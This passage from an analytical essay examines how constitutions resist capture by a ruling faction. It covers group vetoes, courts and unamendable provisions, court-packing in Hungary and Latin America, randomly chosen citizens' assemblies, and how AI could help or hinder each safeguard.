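Calhoun wrote of "interests, orders, classes, or portions" of a community, so his theory didn't require the groups to be ethnic. Federations already ask regions for separate consent. Regions have the advantage that a faction can't easily create one, although a government may be able to redraw their borders.

Groups defined by occupation are easier to manipulate. Until 2021, bills and motions from individual members of Hong Kong's legislature needed separate majorities of members elected by districts and members elected mainly by professions and industries. Some of the industry seats had fewer than 200 voters, many of them companies or associations. Government bills needed only one majority, so the rule restrained the opposition far more than the government. Ireland elects 43 of its 60 senators from panels for fields such as agriculture and labour,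 but the voters are councillors and members of parliament, so parties control the result. AI could also replace most workers in an occupation while the occupation's representatives kept their veto.

Age groups would be much harder to infiltrate, because the state already records dates of birth. An amendment could require separate majorities of voters aged under 35, 35 to 59, and 60 or over. The groups tend to use different media, so a faction that controlled one popular service might reach only one of them. But each group could block changes that the others badly needed. Most voters under 35 opposed leaving the European Union in 2016, so such a rule would have stopped Brexit. Older voters could use it to protect a pension guarantee that younger people had to pay for.

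### Deadlock and its remedies

Critics of group vetoes, such as Horowitz (2014) in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, warn of "immobilism", in which a government can't act and nobody can change the rules that block it. Northern Ireland's largest parties can bring down its whole executive by walking out, and the region went without a functioning one from 2002 to 2007, 2017 to 2020 and 2022 to 2024. Euronews Albania's *Kosovo’s Constitutional Court* describes how the lack of a Serb deputy speaker helped keep Kosovo's parliament from starting work for months after the February 2025 election. A faction could exploit such paralysis by promising to govern without the veto.

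Defenders reply that Belgium still managed to turn itself into a federation under its special-majority rule. Language groups have used its "alarm bell", which lets three quarters of a group suspend an ordinary bill for 30 days while the cabinet seeks a compromise, only twice. Haymond attributes this partly to the high threshold and partly to the many subjects that each community already controls. Deadlock also does less harm when a veto covers only constitutional amendments, because the government can still pass budgets and ordinary laws. That is a good reason to keep group vetoes narrow, provided that they still cover electoral law and the group's own seats.

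Other defenders would keep a broad veto but make groups justify using it. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* proposes a test based on reasons that other groups could accept, with human rights law as a guide. Schwartz would presume that vetoes over language, flags and national identity are legitimate, but let others rebut that presumption by showing that the measure does no appreciable harm. He doubts that the Irish-medium bill would have harmed unionists enough for a veto to pass this test. Such tests could expose a group that was blocking a repeal in return for money. They work less well against a group that a faction has paid to consent, because a group doesn't have to justify declining to use its veto.

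Somebody must also apply the test. Levy and O’Flynn (2024) examine "umpires" that could review vetoes and prevent misuse, and Schwartz expects some judicial supervision to be unavoidable. Bosnia already sends unresolved disputes over vital interests to its Constitutional Court. McCulloch counts nine such cases between 1996 and 2013, and the court agreed in four of them that a proposal would harm the group.

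## Whether courts can protect unamendable provisions

Bosnia's judges can overrule a group's veto. In some other countries, judges can strike down a constitutional amendment that every chamber and group has approved, in order to protect an unamendable provision, a part of the constitution that no majority may lawfully change. Even a faction that has won every vote it needs can't change such a provision, as long as the judges are willing to stop it.

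### Where judges get the power

The best-known unamendable provision is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law. It forbids any amendment that affects human dignity, the principles of democracy and the rule of law, the division of the country into Länder, or their basic role in lawmaking. Its drafters had seen a supermajority destroy the Weimar constitution. In March 1933 the Reichstag voted by well over two thirds to let Hitler's government make laws on its own, after police had arrested the Communist members or driven them into hiding.

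Article 79(3) does not specify who should enforce it. Halmai points out in *The Evolution and Gestalt of the Hungarian Constitution* that the judges of the Federal Constitutional Court gave themselves that power by interpretation. They have never used it to strike down an amendment.

India's judges went further, because their constitution has no such article. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (April 1973), the Supreme Court ruled seven to six that Parliament could amend any part of the constitution but could not destroy its "basic structure". The majority judges differed on what that structure contains, but their lists included democracy, secularism and the separation of powers. Within days the government chose a dissenter as chief justice, passing over three more senior judges who had all voted with the majority. The court still used the doctrine in 1975 against an amendment that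 protected Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's election from legal challenge, and in 1980 against one that barred courts from reviewing amendments.

Kenya's courts also blocked constitutional amendments, but ultimately on narrower grounds. The Building Bridges amendments, backed by President Uhuru Kenyatta and the opposition leader Raila Odinga, would have created the post of prime minister and 70 new constituencies. Both houses of parliament and more than 40 of the 47 county assemblies approved them. Two lower courts stopped the amendments in 2021, partly on the basic structure doctrine. In March 2022 six of the seven Supreme Court judges rejected that doctrine for Kenya. The court still blocked the amendments because the president had started them through a procedure reserved for ordinary citizens. A faction that followed the correct procedure could have avoided this defeat.

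The Israeli legal scholar Yaniv Roznai has developed the fullest theory of why such limits exist. *Unconstitutional constitutional amendments* (Roznai, 2014) explains how an amendment can be unconstitutional even though it becomes part of the constitution. Roznai argues that the people make a constitution and delegate to certain bodies a limited power to change it. As the people's agents, those bodies may repair or improve the constitution, but only the people may replace it. On this view, a limit exists even where the text does not mention one, as in India.

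### Five judges instead of 67 senators

An unamendable provision is worth only as much as the judges who enforce it, and a faction needs far fewer judges than legislators.

| Country | Votes needed to amend | Judges needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 67 senators, 290 representatives and 38 states | 5 of 9 |
| Germany | 420 Bundestag members and 46 Bundesrat votes | 5 of the 8 in a senate of the court |
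| Hungary | 133 members of parliament | 8 of 15 |

American judges don't review the content of amendments, but they can change what the existing text means. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (Roznai, 2017) notes that changing an interpretation often has more effect than a formal amendment. To appoint a justice, a president needs only a simple majority of the senators voting. Aziz Huq told Gultasli that this has always made the Supreme Court political, and that Donald Trump began his second term with six justices aligned with his party, three of whom he had appointed.

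A faction that can enlarge the court need not wait for vacancies. If f of the court's n judges already side with the faction, it needs n − 2f + 1 new seats for a majority. On a court of nine with three friendly judges, four new seats would give it seven of thirteen. In the United States, an ordinary statute sets the number of justices.

### How Fidesz took over Hungary's court

Between 2010 and 2013, Fidesz changed who nominated Hungary's constitutional judges, how many there were and what they could decide. Parliament elects the judges by a two-thirds vote, as it did before the changes. Until 2010, however, a committee with one member from each party had to nominate them first, so the government normally needed some opposition support. Fidesz gave itself control of the nominations that year, then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15 and filled the new seats.

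Hungary's government cut the constitutional court's powers when the judges ruled against it. In October 2010 they unanimously struck down a retroactive 98 per cent tax on severance pay for public employees. According to Halmai, the government responded the same day by proposing constitutional amendments to allow such taxes and remove most of the court's power to review budget and tax laws. The court could still review these laws for breaches of a few rights, and in 2011 it struck down much of the reenacted tax for violating the right to human dignity.

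By December 2012 Fidesz had chosen seven of the court's fifteen judges. That month the court annulled a set of "transitional provisions" that parliament had declared part of the constitution without using the amendment procedure. In February 2013, when an eighth Fidesz judge joined, it struck down parts of a law that let parliament decide which churches to recognise. Parliament responded in March with the Fourth Amendment, which wrote most of the annulled provisions into the constitution and barred the court from reviewing the content of any amendment. A ninth Fidesz judge joined in April. In May a majority of the court accepted this restriction, although Judge András Bragyova argued in dissent that the court should have judged the amendment by the rules in force when parliament passed it, according to Verfassungsblog.

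In November 2016 a minority in parliament blocked a Fidesz amendment by two votes, but the court soon did part of what it was meant to do. The amendment would have blocked the resettlement of migrants and required every state body to defend Hungary's "constitutional identity". Within about a month of the vote, the court took up a petition that had been waiting for a year and developed a doctrine of constitutional identity that Hungary could invoke against EU law. Parliament added the idea to the constitution in 2018, once Fidesz had two thirds again.

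Bánkuti and Scheppele describe how Fidesz placed loyalists in long-term posts from which they could veto later governments' decisions. But in August 2026 most of the judges Fidesz had chosen refused to block Tisza's amendments, citing the bar on such review that Fidesz had written in 2013. András Patyi wrote that as a scholar he found some of the amendments doubtful, but that as a judge he had no power to review them. The court's president, Péter Polt, dissented and wanted the court to develop new doctrine, as it had in 2012 and 2016. Verfassungsblog describes this as a reversal, because the judges in 2012 had resisted Fidesz as it dismantled checks on its power, while Polt's approach would have protected what Fidesz built.

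Polt was also one of the four judges who lost their seats under the Seventeenth Amendment's age limit of 70. CMS's *Hungarian government proposes constitutional amendments* notes that the same limit had applied until 2013. Windisch's *Hende Csaba sem maradhat tovább alkotmánybíró* (2026) explains that a fifth judge, Csaba Hende, lost his seat under the same amendment's bar on long-serving members of parliament, because an existing law disqualifies judges who can no longer stand for election. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary rushed constitutional changes undermine rule of law* (2026) criticised the speed of these changes, while an essay on Verfassungsblog defended them as exceptional and temporary repairs.

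In July parliament elected Tisza's nominee, Pál Sonnevend, to the Constitutional Court by 138 votes to six, while Fidesz boycotted the vote (ta3, *Maďarsko má nového ústavného sudcu. Nominanta Tiszy zvolili poslanci, Fidesz hlasovanie bojkotoval*, 2026). Critics compared the accelerated procedure to Orbán's methods (HRT, *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda*, 2026). In September parliament elected five more Tisza nominees by 137 votes to six (ma.hu, *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait*, 2026). They will serve for nine years (Molnár, *Alkotmánybíróvá választották a Tisza öt jelöltjét*, 2026). Tisza had chosen six of the court's fifteen judges in less than two months, and needs two more for a majority.

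Tisza also gave up some control through the Seventeenth Amendment, which restored the court's power to review tax and budget laws and lets the judges elect their own president again. Fazekas and colleagues welcome both changes, but they also wanted to replace every judge elected without meaningful opposition involvement and to give today's opposition a real part in choosing the successors.

### Term limits that only judges would remove

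In Latin America, judges have removed term limits that presidents could not get rid of by other means.

| Country | What stood in the president's way | How judges removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Nicaragua, 2009 | Daniel Ortega's party lacked the three fifths of legislators needed for an amendment | Judges allied with Ortega set the limits aside |
| Honduras, 2015 | The constitution forbade any change to its ban on re-election | The constitutional chamber struck down the ban |
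| Bolivia, 2017 | Voters had refused Evo Morales another term in a 2016 referendum | The constitutional tribunal ruled that the limits violated human rights |
| El Salvador, 2021 | The constitution forbade any change to its rules on re-election | New judges ruled that the ban applied to the previous president, not the sitting one |

In Nicaragua, the president of the Supreme Court notified the other judges of the vote after business hours. Only judges from Ortega's party had heard about it informally, so the opposition judges did not attend and pro-government substitutes took their places. The ruling allowed Ortega to run for re-election in 2011. His party then won more than three fifths of the seats in the legislature, and in 2014 it removed the term limits from the constitution.

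El Salvador's legislature influenced its court's ruling on re-election more openly. On 1 May 2021 it removed all the judges of the constitutional chamber without a hearing and appointed replacements the same day, ignoring the constitution's selection procedure. Four months later the new judges allowed President Bukele to seek a second consecutive term. Olmedo counts six provisions that prohibited this, including one that stripped citizens of their political rights for promoting re-election. Honduras had replaced most of its constitutional chamber in 2012, three years before its court's ruling on re-election.

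In *The Threat to Latin American Term Limits*, Gedan finds that all four presidents benefited from arguments supposedly based on human rights treaties. The reasoning was that term limits restrict a politician's right to stand for office and voters' right to choose. This reasoning is not absurd, but it treats a rule meant to protect political competition as a threat to it.

*Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon, 2020) defines such decisions as constitutional interpretation that intentionally attacks the minimum core of electoral democracy. In the weak form of abusive review, judges approve what the government has done, while in the strong form they dismantle democracy themselves, for instance by banning opposition parties. Venezuela's Supreme Court used the strong form after the opposition won the legislature in 2015, when it nullified the legislature's powers in a series of rulings.

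Governments use courts for this purpose because people tend to respect a judgment even when they dislike the result. Foreign governments are also slower to punish a president who relies on a ruling than one who openly defies the constitution. This respect helps a government most when the judges' purpose is hard to prove. Landau and Dixon look for signs of that purpose, such as irregular dismissals of judges, odd procedures and sudden departures from precedent. They treat Thailand as a difficult case because the judges who banned parties linked to Prime Minister Thaksin Shinawatra may have sincerely believed that he was the greater danger to democracy.

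A government can use even the basic structure doctrine for its own ends. *Can abusive borrowing itself be abusive*, a 2021 essay on Dixon and Landau's work, lists the doctrine among the ideas that the two consider open to abuse. A captured court could declare a faction's privileges part of the basic structure and strike down their repeal, even if nine tenths of parliament had voted for the repeal.

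A high amendment threshold may also make the court a more attractive target. Poland's Law and Justice party won a parliamentary majority in 2015 but too few seats to amend the constitution. It instead took control of the constitutional court, which the threshold did not protect, and used ordinary statutes to achieve similar ends.

### Protecting the judges

Staggered terms slow the capture of a court. Suppose a court has nine judges with eighteen-year terms, and one seat falls vacant every two years. A faction that starts with no friendly judges gets two appointments in each four-year parliament it controls, so it must win three elections in a row to appoint a majority. If it has a 30 per cent chance of winning the first election and a 60 per cent chance of winning each of the next two, it succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. But if it can add ten seats by statute, it needs to win only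 one election.

Dividing appointments among several bodies helps if no single faction controls them all. Italy's parliament, president and senior judges each choose five of the fifteen constitutional judges, so a faction that held both parliament and the presidency could choose ten. South Korea divides the nine seats on its constitutional court among the president, the National Assembly and the chief justice. When the Assembly impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024, party disputes had left the Assembly's three seats vacant. Removing Yoon required six votes, so each of the six remaining judges could have prevented it alone. Two more judges joined before the court removed Yoon in April 2025.

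The Bundestag and Bundesrat each elect half of Germany's constitutional judges by a two-thirds vote, which forces the main parties to agree on moderate candidates. The same threshold constrains parties much less in Hungary, where two thirds of a single chamber can both pass an amendment and choose the judges who would review it. A party with that many seats does not need to compromise on either. A higher threshold for judges than for amendments would help, but the party could lower it by amendment unless another body had to agree.

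Supermajority appointments can also lead to deadlock. Spain's parties took more than five years, until June 2024, to agree on new members for the council that appoints senior judges. In July 2025 the Bundestag called off a vote on three nominees to the constitutional court when support for one of them collapsed, and it filled the seats only in September, after the parties had changed candidates. If old judges stay until parliament replaces them, as in Germany, deadlock favours the existing court. If they leave anyway, a faction that wants no judicial review can refuse to fill their seats.

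Germany strengthened its constitutional court in December 2024, after events in Hungary and Poland. Until then, a simple majority of the Bundestag could have enlarged the court or changed the judges' terms. An amendment put the number of judges (sixteen in two senates), their single twelve-year terms, their retirement age of 68 and the binding force of their rulings into the Basic Law. If either chamber takes too long to fill a seat, the other can now fill it, which prevents a blocking minority in one chamber from keeping the seat vacant. But the two-thirds requirement for electing judges remains in an ordinary statute, so a faction with a simple majority in the Bundestag could try to lower it.

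### What AI adds to an attack on a court

A faction with better AI could choose its judges more carefully. Models can read everything a candidate has published, including judgments, articles and speeches, and estimate how that person would vote on a future amendment. As an invented example, suppose the faction appoints five of nine judges and the other four oppose it, so it needs all five votes to win. If each appointee independently votes its way 80 per cent of the time, it wins 33 per cent of the time. If better selection raises the 80 per cent to 95, it wins 77 per cent of the time. A small gain in predicting how judges will vote can therefore matter more than a small gain in predicting how voters will.

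A law can restrict this use of AI. In 2019, France made it a crime to use named judges' data to analyse or predict how they decide cases. But such a law would be difficult to enforce against a government, and a faction could do the work secretly or abroad. Opponents could also use the same tools openly to expose a candidate's likely votes before an appointment, which would help them most where the appointment needs their consent. Candidates might respond by writing as little as possible, which would leave everyone with less evidence of how they would vote.

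People could also use AI to overwhelm a court with petitions. A court that can decide 100 cases a year would need ten years to decide 1,000. The judges could use AI to sort the petitions, but a faction that controlled the AI's supplier might then influence which ones they saw. Hearing challenges to amendments first would keep the important case from getting lost. But if the court also had to suspend each amendment until it ruled, opponents could file many petitions to delay amendments with broad support.

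AI may be most useful to a faction for drafting amendments. Article 79(3) protects principles, so a faction can search for changes that respect them on paper but weaken them in practice. It could have one model draft an amendment and another, trained on the court's past rulings, look for grounds to reject it, then revise the draft until few grounds remained. It could also divide one large change into several small ones. If judges would reject any amendment that reduced the opposition's chance of winning an election by more than 10 percentage points, the faction might pass five that each reduced it by 8. Judges can prevent this by considering the amendments together, though they would need to recognise which ones are related. The faction might also predict rulings poorly, since courts have decided few cases of this kind.

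AI can make a captured court's rulings more convincing. Landau and Dixon expect the most effective abusive rulings to be well reasoned and orthodox, because obvious pretexts give a government little legitimacy. Writing such rulings used to require skilled lawyers who were willing to do it, but a model could now produce a dozen plausible opinions overnight. Outsiders would then have to judge a court's independence more by how its judges were chosen and less by the quality of their opinions.

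### Judges against a supermajority

Critics of the basic structure doctrine object that a few unelected judges should not overrule most of a country's representatives. A parliament that dislikes a constitutional ruling can usually respond with an amendment, but under this doctrine judges can strike down the amendment too. Kesavananda was decided by a single vote, and it has limited every Indian parliament since. In 2014 India's parliament voted almost unanimously to give politicians and outside experts a role in appointing senior judges, and more than half the states ratified the amendment. The Supreme Court struck it down in 2015 by four votes to one. The judges may have been right to fear political interference, but their ruling also preserved judges' own control over appointments.

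*Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendment* (Sijoria 2018) defends the doctrine against the charge that it is undemocratic, arguing that it has a basis in the constitution and reflects the true nature of democracy. Roznai's theory supports a similar defence, since judges who enforce the limits of a delegated power protect the people against their agents. This defence is persuasive when a party with 53 per cent of the vote uses a seat bonus to rewrite the constitution alone. It is weaker when parties from across the country agree, or when voters approve the change in a referendum after a long debate. Roznai accepts this difference and would have judges intervene less as the amendment process becomes more open and inclusive. But judges would then have to assess the quality of consent, and a captured court could easily misjudge it on purpose.

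Giving judges only the power to delay amendments would require less trust in them. They could suspend a suspicious amendment until after the next election, and it would then take effect if the new parliament and the voters approved it. Landau and Dixon think that reviewing amendments can sometimes act as a "speed bump" against democratic erosion, and this power would make the delay explicit. A captured court could still obstruct a repeal, but only for a few years. The power would not have helped in Nicaragua or Bolivia, because the judges there were not reviewing an amendment. Stopping them would have required a rule against courts setting aside the constitution's text and somebody other than the court in question to enforce it.

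## Whether randomly chosen citizens can act as gatekeepers

A citizens' assembly is a body chosen by lot from the population, as many countries choose jurors. This method of selection is called sortition. The assembly usually has between 50 and 200 members, who hear evidence on a public question, discuss it and vote. Some reformers would make such an assembly a gatekeeper, so that no amendment could take effect without its approval. A faction can pack a court years in advance because it knows which seats will decide the case, but it can't do that to an assembly whose members haven't been picked yet.

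The proposals differ in how much they would send to a citizens' assembly. Lots to Gain, a newsletter, wants every change to the US Constitution to need the approval of a national citizens' convention, which would meet automatically every ten years. The model constitution in Democracy Journal's *The Democracy Constitution* would use a citizens' assembly only for amendments that abridge rights, and Congress would decide which ones do. A captured Congress could therefore avoid the assembly by declaring that its amendment abridged no rights. Under newDemocracy Foundation's *Citizen-Led Constitutional Change* (2018), existing institutions would set the agenda, self-selected teams would write drafts, and representative panels of citizens would review them.

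### The odds in a room of a hundred

Suppose an amendment needs 67 votes from 100 members drawn at random. If the members vote as they would have before the draw, the chance of approval depends only on public support. A larger assembly would match public opinion more closely.

| Public support | 100 members, 67 votes needed | 500 members, 335 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 0.1% | Practically zero |
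| 60% | 9% | Below 0.1% |
| 65% | 38% | 19% |
| 70% | 78% | 93% |
| 75% | 97% | Over 99.9% |

Choosing citizens by lottery also removes the extra seats that an electoral system can give the largest party. Tisza won 53 per cent of the list vote in Hungary. If everyone voted along party lines, a random panel of 100 citizens would have only about a one in 300 chance of including at least 67 Tisza supporters, the number needed for a two-thirds majority.

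A faction could improve its odds by resubmitting a rejected amendment to a new assembly. If 60 per cent of the public supported the amendment, the faction would have a 62 per cent chance of winning over at least one of ten separate assemblies of 100 members. With 500 members in each, that chance would be below 1 per cent. A long wait before anyone could resubmit a rejected amendment would also limit repeated attempts.

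Mass persuasion is harder to guard against. If a faction uses AI to raise public support for its proposal from 60 to 70 per cent, the chance that the assembly approves it rises from 9 to 78 per cent, even if the faction never contacts a member. The assembly then protects the constitution only if hearing the other side changes members' minds.

### Mongolia's compulsory poll

The best evidence that randomly chosen citizens can act as gatekeepers comes from Mongolia. In February 2017 its parliament required a deliberative poll before it could amend certain parts of the constitution, including those on parliament, the president and the prime minister. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens, bring people from that sample together to read briefings, talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again.

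*Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia* (Fishkin and Zandanshatar, 2017) reports that 669 of the 785 people invited to the first poll, that April, came to the capital for a weekend. Support for a second chamber of parliament fell from 61 to 30 per cent, as more participants came to think that the same parties would control both chambers. Support for a single six-year presidential term fell from 61.5 to 41 per cent, while support for letting the prime minister choose the cabinet rose from 57 to 73 per cent. Fishkin developed the method and Zandanshatar proposed the law, so neither is neutral, but Mongolia's statistical office collected the figures.

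Mongolia's parliament did not have to follow the results. It dropped the second chamber but included the single six-year term in its 2019 amendments (Odonkhuu, 2020, *Mongolia’s Long, Participatory Route to Constitutional Reforms*).

Parliament could also change the amendment procedure. On 15 August 2022 the Constitutional Court struck down a limit on how many ministers could sit in parliament. Odonkhuu's *Will Recent Constitutional Amendments Promote Political Pluralism in Mongolia?* reports that parliament changed the law on amendment procedure on 24 August and amended the constitution to match the ruling the next day. Ten days is far too short for a national deliberative poll. A gatekeeper that exists only in a statute offers little protection against a faction that controls parliament. Mongolia may soon revisit the subject, since its president called for constitutional reform before resigning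 amid corruption allegations, according to Euronews' *Mongolia faces snap presidential vote as outgoing leader calls for constitutional reform* (2026).

### Ireland, Iceland and German-speaking Belgium

Ireland's citizens' assemblies only give advice. Parliament decides whether to hold a referendum, and voters decide the result. The assembly that considered abortion in 2016 and 2017 had 99 randomly chosen members and a Supreme Court judge as chair. It heard 25 experts and reviewed 300 of about 12,000 submissions, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *The Irish abortion referendum*. The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reported that members voted 51 to 38 for a clause that would let parliament make the law. In another vote, 64 per cent supported abortion without restriction as to reasons.

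In the 2018 referendum, 66 per cent of voters approved the change. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland*, calls the similarity to the assembly's votes "a striking correlation", but both of the assembly's majorities were below two thirds. Its members were not voting on the final text, and 87 per cent of them wanted to change the old clause in some way. Even so, an assembly that needed 67 votes out of 100 might have blocked an amendment that voters clearly wanted.

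In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments that had also begun in an assembly. The Citizens' Assembly had recommended that the constitution oblige the state to take "reasonable measures" to support care in the home and the wider community, but the government's text committed the state only to "strive to support" care within families. Bürgerrat's *"No" in referendums on gender equality* gives the No vote as 73.9 per cent on care and 67.7 per cent on widening the definition of the family. Glennon thinks the weaker wording and the lack of a worked-out policy probably contributed to the defeat. The assembly never voted on the wording put to voters, so a gatekeeper assembly would need to vote last, on the final text.

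Iceland's draft constitution of 2011 is weaker evidence about sortition. A forum of about 950 randomly chosen people discussed what values it should express, but the 25 people who wrote it had won their places in an election, and Parliament appointed them after the Supreme Court annulled the result. In an advisory referendum in 2012, two thirds of those voting wanted the draft to be the basis of a new constitution, but Parliament let the draft lapse the next year.

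German-speaking Belgium, a self-governing community of about 80,000 people, made its system of citizens' assemblies permanent in 2019. A council of 24 citizens, who serve for 18 months, chooses topics and convenes separate assemblies, chosen by lot, to discuss them. The community's parliament must consider the recommendations but can refuse them if it explains why. The standing council is the useful part for a gatekeeper, because politicians can't keep a subject off its agenda.

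### Questions and briefings

A biased briefing can influence every member at once. In a country of 10 million voters, a faction with 60 per cent support would need to convert 700,000 more people to reach 67 per cent, but only about seven assembly members.

In *Mongolia's (flawed) experiment with deliberative polling in constitutional reform*, Odonkhuu (2017) objected that the ruling party had appointed every member of the council in charge of the first poll and chosen the themes in advance. The briefing booklet gave five pages to a proposed State Control Organization and only one or two to each other issue. He also thought some questions were leading. Fishkin and Zandanshatar replied that two of the questions he quoted were not in the questionnaire and that the third was balanced when quoted in full. They also pointed out that the booklet listed arguments for and against each proposal. The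 participants did not do everything the ruling party wanted, since they rejected its plan for parliament and local councils to elect the president.

Mongolia's second poll, in 2023, shows that authorities can also influence a result by changing the questions or by interpreting the answers. A parliamentary committee asked the council to reduce its 57 questions, reword some of them and add one on revising the whole constitution. The final questionnaire had 22 questions. According to Odonkhuu, most participants opposed frequent amendments, but the authorities presented their answers as support for an amendment. For example, participants had favoured increasing parliament's capacity to represent citizens, and officials took this to mean more members. *Deliberative Polling® Leads to New Constitutional Amendment in Mongolia*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that 82 per cent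 of participants with an opinion supported a larger parliament. The amendment had opposition support and introduced some proportional seats, which the ruling party did not need, so it is a poor example of capture. A more selfish majority could still use the same methods. A yes-or-no vote on a finished text would leave officials much less to interpret.

Ireland has a partial model for neutral briefings. Its Electoral Commission informs voters about referendums but may not promote a result, according to the commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024). A government may be able to influence who runs such a commission, so opponents of an amendment should also be able to write part of the briefing and choose some of the experts.

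### Who gets into the room

A lottery can only seat people who agree to take part, and they may differ from those who refuse. In March 2024 interviewers questioned 3,557 Irish voters leaving polling stations. About 41 per cent said they had voted Yes on the family amendment, but only 32 per cent of the votes counted were Yes. The Irish Electoral Commission's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2025) concludes that people who voted No had probably refused to answer more often. The sample's demographic profile was as expected, so quotas for age or sex would not have corrected the error. If an assembly had the same bias, an amendment with 60 per cent support in the country would have about 69 per cent support among the members. Its chance of approval would rise from 9 per cent to more than 70 per cent.

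Organisers often invite thousands of people, then use software to choose a panel from those who volunteer, matching the population on several traits. This gives volunteers a reason to lie about their traits. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 seats, and 20 seats are reserved for people who left school early. If only 25 volunteers left school early, each has an 80 per cent chance of a seat, compared with about 8 per cent for everyone else. If 40 of the faction's supporters falsely claim to have left school early, they can expect about twelve seats instead of three.

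Some selection methods make the problem worse. Leximin raises the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers as far as the quotas allow, then the next lowest. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, point out that someone who guesses which traits the algorithm needs, and claims them, can raise their own chance to 100 per cent. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes a method that makes the choice as random as the quotas permit, and proves that under certain assumptions no other method limits manipulation better. But no algorithm removes the incentive in the example, because the scarce seats must go to somebody who claims the trait. Organisers can check age and address against official records, but not political opinions. A faction could use AI to work out which answers would help its supporters most, but only those who had been invited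 could use the advice.

Recruiters can also undermine the lottery. In early 2018, a random check revealed that one recruiter for Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had found seven new members through friends and family instead of knocking on doors. The assembly could no longer determine its majority view on four questions, according to its *Statement from the Citizens' Assembly*. Seven friendly members are also about what a faction with 60 supporters out of 100 would need to reach a two-thirds majority.

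### Pressure after the draw

Once citizens have been drawn, a faction can try to bribe or threaten them as it would legislators, using pressures such as their debts and employers. They may be cheaper to bribe than legislators, since they have no seat to lose and no voters to punish them. Random selection leaves the faction little time to find out what each member wants, though AI would shorten that search.

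Members would be harder to reach if they were kept in a hotel without their phones, as juries sometimes are. This would be reasonable for a final weekend but not for months, because people with small children or insecure jobs would refuse to serve. Members drop out of long assemblies even without isolation. *Selection of members*, from Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, records 53 replacements after October 2016 in an assembly with 99 ordinary members. A term of a few weeks would reduce dropouts and the time available for bribery, but it would also give members less time to find a trap in a complicated amendment.

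Secret votes would make bribery harder, though less so for a buyer with no rival. Openness also matters, because outsiders can catch a misleading expert only if they can hear the testimony. An assembly could pursue both aims by broadcasting its hearings and publishing its briefings, as Ireland's did with its plenary meetings and documents, while keeping individual votes secret and withholding members' names until afterwards. But if names are withheld, the public can't report a member who is secretly a campaigner. Ireland's assembly replaced a man after his links to a pro-choice group emerged, according to the Wexford Echo (2016). An independent auditor with access to the names could do some of that checking.

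### AI as mediator and adviser

The newest designs give AI the largest role. *Habermolt* (2026) describes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because participants have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. In a gatekeeper assembly, whoever supplied the representatives could influence every vote. *Agora* (2026) describes a more cautious design, in which AI personas teach people to find consensus themselves.

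In 2024, Tessler and colleagues ran the main experiment on AI mediation, testing a system called the Habermas Machine in the United Kingdom. Participants wrote down their opinions on a question. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each person would rank them, and put forward the one with the best overall ranking. Participants then criticised this statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and tended to find them clearer and more impartial.

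If three drafts were almost equally acceptable to the group, a faction that controlled such a mediator could always put forward the one most favourable to the amendment, and members would never see the other two. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) warns against "cooking the books" by silencing minority views, and suggests that human facilitators could edit AI drafts before sharing them. Publishing every draft would be a stronger check. A gatekeeper also needs a mediator less than other assemblies do, because it only has to accept or reject a text.

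Private advice is probably the greater danger. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes an AI "expert on tap" that could answer members' questions from vetted material or from the web. But members will also ask their own assistants at home. Users of the covertly biased chatbot in the eight-week experiment rarely discussed the subject it was biased on, but assembly members would discuss the amendment often, so a biased assistant would have many chances to influence them. The assembly could provide its own assistants, perhaps one chosen by each side, and keep records of their answers for auditors. But it would have to isolate members to stop them from using other assistants.

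### Whether a lottery gives a mandate

Nobody elects the members of a citizens' assembly, and voters who dislike its decision can't remove them. A government with two thirds of the seats could fairly ask why 34 randomly chosen citizens should be able to stop it. Welp (2026), in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism*, doubts that such bodies can restore trust. If that is right, a faction could campaign against the assembly and then ignore it. Heimann (2026), in *In Switzerland, the real debate on citizens’ assemblies begins now*, sees no crisis and thinks the most exciting phase is about to start.

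Defenders can reply that a gatekeeper can't make law, only leave the existing constitution in place, and that countries already trust juries to send people to prison. Fishkin and Zandanshatar add that a deliberating sample represents "what the entire country would think" if everyone could consider the question in depth. That is a reason to take the sample's advice seriously, but voters never agreed to be bound by what they would think if they were better informed.

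Leaving the constitution in place can also protect a faction that has already rewritten it. If 60 per cent of the public wanted to repeal the faction's privileges, nine assemblies in ten would fail to produce 67 votes for repeal. Under simple majority rule, the repeal would pass 97 per cent of the time, but an amendment that 55 per cent of the public opposed would have a 13 per cent chance of passing.

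A refusal could instead trigger a referendum, so that voters would make the final decision after reading the assembly's reasons. This largely answers the objection about a mandate, but it also returns the decision to the people the faction's AI has been trying to persuade, most of whom will not have spent several weekends hearing the other side.

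## Whether outside guarantors can stop capture

Legislators, judges and randomly chosen citizens all live in the country whose constitution they protect, so a faction that controls the country's police, jobs and AI services can pressure any of them. An external guarantor is a foreign state, international body or higher level of government that commits to protecting a constitution. A domestic faction can't dismiss or outvote it, and a country that breaks a promise to it may lose money or allies.

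New democracies have the most to gain from such promises. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik argued in 2000 that this explains who wanted a strong European Convention on Human Rights. In the negotiations of 1949 and 1950, recently restored democracies such as Italy and France supported a binding court, but Britain and the Scandinavian democracies resisted. Governments that feared a return to dictatorship wanted to bind their successors, while secure ones saw mainly a loss of sovereignty.

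A guarantee deters a faction if the expected penalty exceeds what the faction gains from capture. A faction that values capture at €10 billion would ignore a 5 per cent chance of losing €100 billion but not a 90 per cent chance of losing €18 billion.

### What guarantors can do

| Guarantor | Its main power | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
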